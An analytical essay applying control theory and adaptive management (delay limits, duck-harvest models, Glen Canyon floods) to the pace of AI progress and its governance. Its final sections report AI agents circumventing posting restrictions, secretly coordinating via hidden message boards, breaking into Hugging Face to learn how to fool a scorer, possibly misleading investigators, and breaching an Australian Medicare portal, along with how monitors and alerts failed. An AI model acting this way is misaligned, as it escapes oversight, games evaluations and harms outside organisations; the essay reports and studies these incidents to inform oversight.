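Delay makes the problem worse. The derivation starts from a theorem in Stein's lecture that, if the loop is stable, $S = 0$ for a signal growing at the system's own rate $p$. Since $S + T = 1$, the response to commands, $T$, must satisfy $T(p) = 1$.

If the response arrives $\tau$ late, $T$ contains the factor $e^{-s\tau}$, where $s$ stands for the signal's growth rate and frequency. At $s = p$ this factor is $e^{-p\tau}$, so the rest of $T$ must equal $e^{p\tau}$ to make the product 1. For a steady oscillation, a delay changes only the timing and not the size, so the rest of $T$ has the same peak as $T$ itself. And a stable system never amplifies a growing signal by more than its peak amplification of steady oscillations, a fact that mathematicians call the maximum modulus principle. Therefore

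$$\|T\|_\infty \ge e^{p\tau} = 2^{\tau/D}, \qquad D = \frac{\ln 2}{p}$$

$D$ is the time a deviation takes to double. The peak of $T$ is at least 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the delay. If a pilot needs a quarter of a second to react, a deviation of the X-29 doubles slightly more than twice in that time, so the peak is at least 4.5.

The loop amplifies the controller's mistakes. $T$ also describes how measurement errors become errors in the system, because the controller can't tell a false reading from a real deviation. A controller with old measurements has to scale them up to estimate the present state, which scales up their errors by the same factor. The loop also becomes more sensitive to model errors. By the converse of the small-gain theorem, if the peak of $T$ is 32, a model error of about 3% at the peak frequency can destabilize the loop.

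Delay also shrinks the range of deviations from which the system can recover. A deviation grows by a factor of $2^{\tau/D}$ before the correction arrives, so the largest one that can still be corrected is smaller by that factor than it would be without delay.

A controller can in principle stabilize a system with a known delay of any length, although the peak soon becomes too high to be workable. If the delay is unknown, there is an absolute limit on how long it can be. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) considered a single linear controller with fixed settings that must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. They proved that this maximum is finite whenever the system has an unstable pole other than zero. For a system with one real unstable pole $p$, the limit is $2/p$, or about 2.9 doubling times, which is a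 third of a second for the X-29. A controller can get arbitrarily close to this limit if the system doesn't first react to a push by moving the wrong way, but Middleton and Miller warn that such a controller may be impractical.

Their result has two exceptions. Controllers whose settings vary over time can tolerate any delay. An ordinary controller can too if deviations accumulate without causing further growth, as water does in a bath with the tap running, because the controller can act gently enough. The damage from delay therefore depends on whether the problem compounds.

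### Five doublings in eighteen months

METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a task takes people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR's doubling time for this horizon was 3.6 months. Suppose a government needs 18 months from the first sign of a new danger until its response takes effect. The time horizon would double five times during that delay, growing by a factor of 32. If growth were half as fast, it would double two and a half times, growing by a factor of about 5.7.

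| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32 | 5.7 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Halving the delay helps exactly as much as halving the growth rate, because only the number of doublings during the delay matters. If the length of the delay were unknown, the limit of 2.9 doublings would correspond to a maximum delay of about 10 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

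Small errors in the doubling time make a large difference to total growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change the factor of 32 to 23 or 47. The horizons themselves are less certain than their growth, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

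The calculation is only an analogy. The delay bound concerns deviations from a target, and nobody is trying to hold task length at a fixed value. AI progress also isn't a linear system with a constant growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI. He thinks the loop is stronger than he had believed, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it. The figure of 32 would be too low if the growth rate rose during the delay and too high if a bottleneck slowed growth.

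Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks may also overstate how well models do real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that ability at real work is growing more slowly than the chart implies.

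If task length doubles every 3.6 months and rules take 18 months to come into force, rules written for today's AI will apply to AI that can handle tasks 32 times as long. Regulators can instead write rules for the AI they expect in 18 months, but then they are relying on a forecast again, and any error in their estimate of what AI can do today grows with the extrapolation.

### Slowing the growth

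In September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued for the first column of remedies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Two developments had persuaded him. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

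Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide.

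In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. He still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days, the delay Gould and Bostock modelled, before using a new model to build better ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

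The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the time was mainly for better protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improving its alignment. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

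The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that the delay will slow progress much less than the waiting periods. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the medians from the group's model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
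| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because other research continues during the delay. A complete six-week halt in the middle of the 18-month example would cut the factor of 32 to about 25, but a loss of two or three days leaves it above 31. A waiting period works differently because it applies again to every new AI model, and so slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Companies can also use the new model for safety research straight away, so a waiting period can slow the growth without slowing the response.

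The six weeks may still have been worth it for the security improvements. But a single company's delay is a weak way to slow AI, because the frontier moves at the speed of the fastest company, and Anthropic's rivals haven't stopped.

Other critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from extremely dangerous AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add up to 12 weeks.

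Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home isn't enough. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how long the response will take. If alignment takes one or two more years, moderate pacing might be enough, but if it takes ten, halving the growth rate still leaves far too many doublings.

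### Speeding up the response

The other remedy is to shorten the delay, and AI may help. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. An AI overseer could read every action of thousands of agents as they work, which no human team could do, and stop a dangerous one within seconds.

But a delay has several parts, as the X-29's control loop did. Suppose the 18 months consist of three months to notice a danger, three to design a response and twelve to agree on it and put it into force. Even if AI eliminated the first two parts, the system would still double more than three times in the remaining year, growing by a factor of 10. Decisions would have to get faster too, and people may reasonably not want to leave those to AI.

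AI also seems less suited to overseeing research than to speeding it up. Its fastest gains have come in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but oversight often requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these weaknesses last, AI will shorten the doubling time more than it shortens the delay.

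Overseers can fail together, too. Aircraft designers protect against broken equipment by running several control channels and using the majority output. If each of three channels fails in one flight hour out of 1,000, independently of the others, at least two will fail in the same hour about three times in a million hours. But identical channels share any mistake in their design. A design error that makes all three fail in one hour out of 100,000 would cause more than three times as many system failures as the independent faults.

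For this reason, Stein explains, the X-29 had three analogue backup channels with simpler control laws alongside its three identical digital ones, and the Space Shuttle added a fifth, different channel to its four identical ones. The Airbus A320 used two brands of microprocessor, with software written by different teams in different programming languages. But channels that work differently also give different outputs when nothing is wrong, so the designers must decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

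Ten copies of one AI model overseeing an eleventh are like identical channels, and their agreement could make people more confident without making them safer. Overseers from different developers, trained on different data, would probably work better, though developers often use similar data and methods. A simple rule that cuts off an agent's network access, whatever the overseers conclude, is closer to the X-29's analogue backup.

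### Do the effects grow as fast as the capabilities?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the premise that society has to keep up with the growth of capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital that could use a new model tomorrow still has to change its procedures, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. If a harm spreads only as fast as organizations adopt AI and doubles every 18 months, it will double once during an 18-month delay in responding, rather than five times.

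This objection is strong for effects such as job losses, which depend on decisions by thousands of employers, but weaker for harms that need little adoption. The swarm in the OpenAI incident did not depend on its targets reorganizing, and companies that build AI can quickly use it in their own research, where METR found the twofold acceleration. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also point to the widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which could slow that automation.

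However, the legislatures and agencies that must respond to AI have habits and procedures similar to those that delay companies' use of it. If both companies and government are slow, the delay in responding lengthens along with the doubling time, and the number of doublings during that delay may hardly change. The three researchers do call for institutional reform, which could shorten the delay.

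They also consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience increases the damage that society can absorb and still recover from, for example through software that is harder to attack or hospitals that can work offline. Each doubling of that capacity allows one more doubling of the harm before a response has to take effect. That takes 18 months for a harm that spreads at the pace of organizations, but only 3.6 months for one that grows as fast as the trend in METR's chart.

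## Adaptive management: acting in order to learn

The controllers described so far use a model they were given. In adaptive management, managers also use feedback to judge which model to trust.

### Actions that steer and inform

In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published a series of papers on what he called dual control. When a controller has incomplete information about its system, its actions must both steer the system and reveal how it responds. The best action for steering is often not the best one for learning.

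The central bank in Brainard's problem faces this conflict if it acts more than once. Uncertainty about the effect of a rate rise led it to raise rates by 1.6 points instead of 2, but the size of the rise also determines how much it learns about that effect. If the effect stays constant and other shocks to inflation have variance $\sigma^2$, a rise of $r$ reduces the variance $v$ of the bank's estimate according to

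$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{after}}} = \frac{1}{v_{\text{before}}} + \frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a rise of 1.6 points cuts the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.39, and a rise of 2 points cuts it to 0.35. The bank learns less from a smaller rise and nothing if it doesn't act, so a bank that plans ahead may act more strongly than today's inflation requires. Engineers call this probing. They can calculate the ideal amount only for very small problems, because the calculation has to cover every estimate the controller might later form as well as everything the system might do.

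Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn applied the idea to fisheries in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (1976). A fisheries agency needs to know how many young fish a given number of spawning adults will produce. If it keeps the spawning stock near one size every year, it learns how many young fish that size produces but nothing about other sizes. A larger stock might produce more young fish, or fewer because of crowding, and the agency can find out only by letting the stock vary.

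The ecologist C. S. Holling extended the approach to environmental policy in general with *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) set out the statistics and the optimization. People have since applied the name to almost any policy that is reviewed occasionally. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine insist on reserving the name for deliberate efforts to reduce the scientific uncertainty that leaves the best action in doubt. Their definition excludes both trial and error and monitoring followed by adjustment.

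### One turn of the cycle

For an agency that regulates duck hunting, the objective might be the largest harvest that the population can support over the long run, and the options might be a few fixed combinations of season length and daily bag limit. Its biologists might disagree about how hunting affects the population. Under the additive hypothesis, hunting deaths add to deaths from other causes. Under the compensatory hypothesis, fewer of the remaining ducks die naturally, which makes up for the ones shot.

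Suppose there are 8 million ducks and the agency opens a long season. The additive model predicts 7.4 million ducks next spring and the compensatory model predicts 8.0 million. Because of weather and counting errors, each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.6 million. Both models start with a weight of 0.5. In spring the agency counts 7.5 million ducks and updates each weight $w_i$ by Bayes' rule:

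$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p(y\mid i)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(y\mid j)}$$

Here $p(y\mid i)$ is the probability density of the count $y$ under model $i$. The count was 1.4 times as likely under the additive model, so that model's weight rises to 0.58 and the other's falls to 0.42. The agency then chooses the season with the best average result under the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

If the additive model is right, its weight takes about six such years to reach 95%. The speed depends on the square of the gap between the models' predictions. With a shorter season, where the predictions differ by only 0.3 million ducks, it would take about 24 years.

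### When an experiment is worth its cost

In passive adaptive management, managers choose whatever looks best under the current weights and learn from what happens. In active adaptive management, they also consider what they would learn from each option, so they may choose one that looks worse today.

Suppose a lake's fish stock is equally likely to be robust or fragile. The table gives the value of a year's fishing, minus any damage to later catches.

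| | Robust stock | Fragile stock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fishing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Heavy fishing | 10 | 0 | 5 |

A passive manager fishes lightly. Both models predict the same result from light fishing, so the weights never change, and the manager may keep fishing lightly forever in a lake that could yield 10.

A year of heavy fishing costs 1 on average. If the manager learns the truth from it, they can then earn 10 or 6 a year. That averages 8, a gain of 2 for every later year. If monitoring costs another 9, the experiment pays as long as the manager will use the answer for at least six more years. If monitoring gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the gain falls to 1 a year and the manager must use the answer for at least eleven years. If it is right only 60% of the time, the experiment never pays, because even after a favourable result heavy fishing would average only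 6 a year, no better than the alternative.

The experiment would never be worthwhile, however many years followed, if one year of heavy fishing would destroy a fragile stock for good. The manager would then earn either 10 or 0 in every later year, an average of 5. But a manager with ten similar lakes could risk heavy fishing in one of them. The test lake would lose 1 a year on average, while each of the other nine would gain 2. Staged releases of AI models rest on similar reasoning.

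### Thirty years of counting mallards

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. Every spring, crews count ducks and ponds from the air across the northern United States and Canada. Biologists also put bands on ducks' legs and use the bands that hunters report to estimate what share of the ducks were shot.

For mallards in the middle of the continent, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service began with four models. Each paired either the additive or the compensatory hypothesis with either strong or weak density dependence, meaning how sharply breeding success falls as the population grows. The agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021) records that all four started with equal weights. Figures for the years in between come from its *AHM Report 2005* (2005) and its report for the 2007 season.

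| | Weight on additive hunting deaths | Weight on weak density dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 58% | 91% |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% |
| 2021 | 72% | over 99% |

The models with strong density dependence lost nearly all their weight. The dispute about hunting, which matters more to hunters, barely changed in a quarter of a century. One reason may be that all four models were missing something, since they all underestimated the population's growth from 9.9 million in 1998 to 11.1 million in 1999. The agency also cautions that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it assumes. In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic stopped the main survey, so the agency set seasons from predictions and left the weights unchanged. *Effects of harvest on waterfowl populations* (2014), a review that treats these weights as important evidence, still found substantial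 uncertainty about how the system works.

In 2022 the agency replaced the four models with a single one that estimates how far a drop in natural deaths offsets deaths from hunting. The parameters in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) suggest an answer between the two original hypotheses, which the agency could not have reached by weighing a purely additive model against a purely compensatory one. In a season with the loosest rules, hunters kill about 14% of adult males, including birds wounded and not retrieved. The model implies that 76% of adult males would survive the year without hunting and that 69% survive with it. If hunting deaths were fully additive, only 66% would survive.

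The agency chooses among a closed season and three sets of hunting rules, called liberal, moderate and restrictive. In the states along the Mississippi, a liberal season lasts 60 days with a limit of six ducks a day, a moderate one 45 days with six ducks, and a restrictive one 30 days with three. A computer finds the option that gives the largest long-term harvest for each combination of mallard and pond numbers. These are some of the results for the 2025 season, following a liberal season in 2024.

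| Mallards (millions) | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |
| 5 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 5.5 | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6 or more | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the season was liberal. Hunters and state officials can look up the rule, and an official who wants a different season has to challenge the objective, the model or the count.

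Learning explains only some of the changes in the rules. Others reflected choices about values. In 2003, at the request of regional councils, the agency agreed not to close the season when mallards were above a set number. Until at least 2021, its objective gave less value to harvests that would leave the population below a goal of 8.5 million. By 2024 the agency had dropped this adjustment and aimed only for the largest long-term harvest, a policy under which it expects an average of 7.8 million mallards. Johnson and Pine add that managers came to see total harvest as a poor proxy for what hunters care about, which is taking part in the hunt and enjoying it.

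The programme has also run almost no experiments. Seasons have been liberal every year since the late 1990s, so the agency still has to guess how many ducks hunters would shoot in a moderate or restrictive one. Its one informative change came in 2002, when it began letting seasons open earlier and close later. It had expected this to raise the harvest rate by about 15%, but by 2024 its estimate was 4%. That estimate comes with a strong warning that reliable conclusions would need control areas and random assignment.

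Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that scientists blame the recent decline in ducks on drought and lost wetlands, not hunting. They may well be right, but three decades of nearly constant hunting rules are a weak test of that explanation. An experiment might not have been worthwhile, though, because mallards were so plentiful for most of those years that the agency would probably have chosen a liberal season whichever hypothesis was true.

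This may soon change. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now sets each season from the previous year's survey, so its *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) informs the rules for 2027–28. According to HuntingLife, the main survey area had 5.9 million mallards in 2026, down 11% in a year and the fewest in more than three decades, though the agency is still expected to recommend liberal seasons. That area includes Alaska and leaves out the Great Lakes states, so the number doesn't exactly match a row of the table. But mallards are approaching the level at which the number of ponds starts to matter, and a first moderate season would give the agency data where it now has only a guess.

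### The floods below Glen Canyon Dam

Managers at Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon, have had far fewer chances to learn. The dam traps the sand that spring floods used to spread along the canyon's banks. In 1996 its operators released a week-long artificial flood of about 1,270 cubic metres a second, more than the turbines can pass. Scientists expected it to lift sand that had built up on the riverbed over several years.

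The sandbars did grow, but much of the sand came from the submerged parts of existing bars, and the sandbars soon eroded again. This first experiment disproved the model behind it. The river carries away most new sand from its tributaries within months, so the managers timed floods in 2004 and 2008 to follow large deliveries of sand. In 2012 they adopted a protocol that links floods to measured sand supplies.

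Researchers learned much less about fish. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed non-native trout to protect the humpback chub, a rare native species, and chub numbers rose. But drought had lowered the reservoir, so the dam was releasing warmer water, which also helps chub. Trout were declining even where nobody removed them. With only one river and no truly comparable untreated stretch, they couldn't separate the causes.

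Smallmouth bass may now invade the same river, and they can pass through the dam more easily when the reservoir is low. Johnson and Pine warn that institutions under this kind of pressure look for a single authoritative prediction. They recommend stating rival hypotheses and deciding in advance how the evidence will change what managers do.

### The record across projects

In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to apply the method. Most never reached the experiment stage, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

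Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) reviewed the literature more systematically in *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems*. Of the 1,336 articles they found, only 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. The search would have missed projects that agencies never wrote up, so the true number of projects is probably higher. But without published data, outsiders can't tell whether anyone learned anything from a project.

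In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (2023), Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues counted the obstacles mentioned in 65 papers on wildlife management. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% were problems with the process itself, such as vague objectives, too little money or staff leaving. 14% concerned laws and institutions, and 13% concerned the ecosystem. These are shares of mentions, so they don't show how many projects each obstacle stopped.

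Most of this evidence concerns failures to carry out the method, and we can't learn whether experiments work from a programme that never ran one. The method itself failed in the Grand Canyon trout removal, where managers acted and monitored but still couldn't tell what had caused the result. It can also fail when the system changes faster than managers learn about it. Runge and Ashander (2023) studied this problem for mallards, whose breeding habitat is shifting with the climate, and developed harvest policies that change over time.

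The distinction doesn't help much in choosing a strategy, because a method that institutions seldom carry out is not much more useful than one that doesn't work. Johnson and Pine argue that the failures are predictable. An official who admits uncertainty invites criticism, and one who changes course seems to concede an earlier mistake. Agencies that promote people for caution and compliance end up with leaders who are bad at learning. Outside pressure adds to the problem. On the Missouri River, a formal committee gave many interests a voice in recovery planning, but some of its stakeholders also worked outside the process to limit what the plan could do.

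Johnson and Pine want agencies to screen every problem before calling a programme adaptive, and to have a senior manager sign off on the reasons. They also want agencies to appoint a trained decision analyst with no policy agenda, keep a running record of each decision and the reasons for it, and reward managers who revise their plans. The proposals draw on long experience, but the article has no data on whether such reforms raise the success rate.

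### When learning destabilizes the system

Engineers have built controllers that learn within seconds, and these revealed another danger. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously during a flight. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller from Honeywell. It raised its gain, the strength of its response to a deviation, until it detected the small oscillation that signals that instability is near, and then lowered the gain.

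This worked on more than 60 flights. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance and probably a misread instrument, the aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin. The adaptive controller had not caused the spin, but it then set off a strong pitching oscillation and failed to reduce its gain as the air grew denser. This prevented Adams from regaining control, and the aircraft broke apart, killing him.

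Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in the 1980s that the problem was more general. Their best-known counterexample is the system

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The designer built the adaptive controller for the first factor only and left out the second, a fast response, as designers routinely do. A fixed feedback gain of 1 would give almost exactly the desired behaviour, and the real loop stays stable up to a gain of 17, so there seems to be plenty of room for error.

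However, a small, steady oscillation in the measurements, about 2.6 times a second, was enough to make the control loop unstable. The adaptive controller adjusts its gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the output. The oscillation appears in both, so their product contains its square, which does not average to zero. The gain therefore creeps upward, even as the system seems to behave well, until the loop becomes unstable. Engineers later found remedies, such as capping the gain or suspending adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise.

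Managers who update model weights can make a similar mistake. Suppose the agency in the earlier example had counted 9.5 million ducks, far more than either model predicted. Bayes' rule would raise the weight of the compensatory model from 0.50 to 0.95, because its prediction of 8.0 million was closer. Yet if that model were true, a count so high would occur only about once in 160 years. Both models are probably missing something, but the weights can't show this because they always add up to 1. Managers have to check separately whether any of their models predicted acceptably.

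### Conditions behind the successes

The mallard programme has had about thirty seasons to compare predictions with results, while Glen Canyon's managers released nine large floods between 1996 and 2023. Johnson and Pine say adaptive management requires decisions that repeat, over time or across places, because otherwise there is no later decision to improve. The duck counts also don't depend on what hunters or state officials would like to find, because government crews in two countries carry them out, and leg bands provide a separate check on the harvest. This advantage may not last, as the agency is now studying how less frequent monitoring would affect the programme.

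Mallard numbers can also recover quickly. They grew from 6.3 million in 1993 to 11.1 million in 1999, so a few good years can repair the damage from a hunting season that proves too generous. The sandbars needed repeated floods, but a disappointing flood did not prevent a better one later.

Finally, managers had the power to act on what they learned. Federal law lets the Fish and Wildlife Service set the limits within which states choose their hunting seasons. European countries have had to create such authority by agreement. Månsson and colleagues report that the countries' joint plan for the pink-footed goose, with shared monitoring and hunting quotas, has brought the population close to its target. Meanwhile, the barnacle goose has gone from threatened to superabundant. Managers can count it as well as they count the pink-footed goose, but the laws that saved it still forbid them to set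 a goal of reducing its numbers.

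## Whether AI can be managed by trial and correction

AI developers already rely on trial and correction. They give a new model to a few people, watch what it does, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and explains its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do, to arrive in a single leap. In 2019 it initially held back its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, studying each system is the best way to learn about the next, and releasing it improves safety by exposing problems while they are still small.

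### Staged release as an experiment

Access to a model usually widens from the developer's staff to trusted outsiders and then to customers, who use the model on the developer's servers. Throughout these stages, the developer can watch what the model does and withdraw it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a safeguard that checks an AI agent's reasoning and actions, for example when the agent handles sensitive data. The safeguard can stop the conversation, but OpenAI warns that it can miss problems. Real use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) describes using a reasoning model to find these failures from the way users respond.

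OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports one complete trial. A limited group of staff used an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's messaging service. Earlier models had given up when they hit the restrictions, but this one spent an hour finding a gap in them and also posted its results on a public website.

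OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that judges a whole session, because each step can look harmless alone. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. But it had designed the safeguards after studying the earlier failures, so catching those again is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the disclosure but objected that such fixes make incidents rarer without removing the model's readiness to break rules to finish a task.

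The trial included action, monitoring and adjustment, but it lacked other parts of the adaptive cycle.

| Part of the cycle | Mallard hunting | Staged release at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Largest long-term harvest | Benefits balanced against several kinds of risk |
| Rival models | Written down, with predictions and weights | Two views of AI progress, without predictions or weights |
| Monitoring | Government crews count the ducks | The company watches its own models |
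| Revision | A published rule, applied every year | Staff judgement after a failure |

OpenAI has not published what the continuous and discontinuous views of progress each predict for a particular release, so a surprising result doesn't clearly count against either view.

Suppose a team expects staff to run 5,000 long sessions with a new model. One hypothesis is that the model breaks a restriction once in 10,000 sessions, and the other is that it does so once in 1,000. The team gives both equal weight and then sees three violations. That result is 11 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so its weight rises to 92%. A team that had not written down its hypotheses could fix the same three violations one by one and conclude that the process was working.

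The team also needs to decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model. If it insisted on 99% certainty, it would keep the model in use after three violations and withdraw it only after the fourth. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company's statement leans towards this kind of standard, favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

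### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the trial on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators connected OpenAI's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face.

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins in May, when agents in training started leaving each other messages in a shared software service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the service, which cleared the messages. The team didn't yet understand the messages' significance, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. The agents broke into Hugging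 Face's systems over the next few days. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. In the evaluation, agents had to exploit flaws in software, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

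OpenAI identified further causes in its training, which had rewarded some cheating and so strengthened it. Agents had also learned to collaborate on shared tasks, and OpenAI believes this habit spread to settings where they were supposed to work alone. The company also tested whether the evaluation's setup was a cause by running it with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

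OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the evaluation. The company has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

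The outside investigation was better at establishing what the agents did than why they did it. Wijk and his two colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. Their remit did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. Because they had so many records to read, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR now wants independent researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data in such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

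The incident also exposed a gap in staged release, in which testing before release is supposed to be the safe stage. OpenAI's monitoring of most of its staff's coding agents did not cover this evaluation, and the agents being tested ran with fewer safeguards than customers' agents do.

### How long the news took

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges documents tabled in the Australian parliament into a timeline that shows how the time after the breach was spent.

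| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | at least 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for a day and a half. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized the company's response. The news took 92 days in total to reach his office. At the growth rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete grows 1.8-fold in that time.

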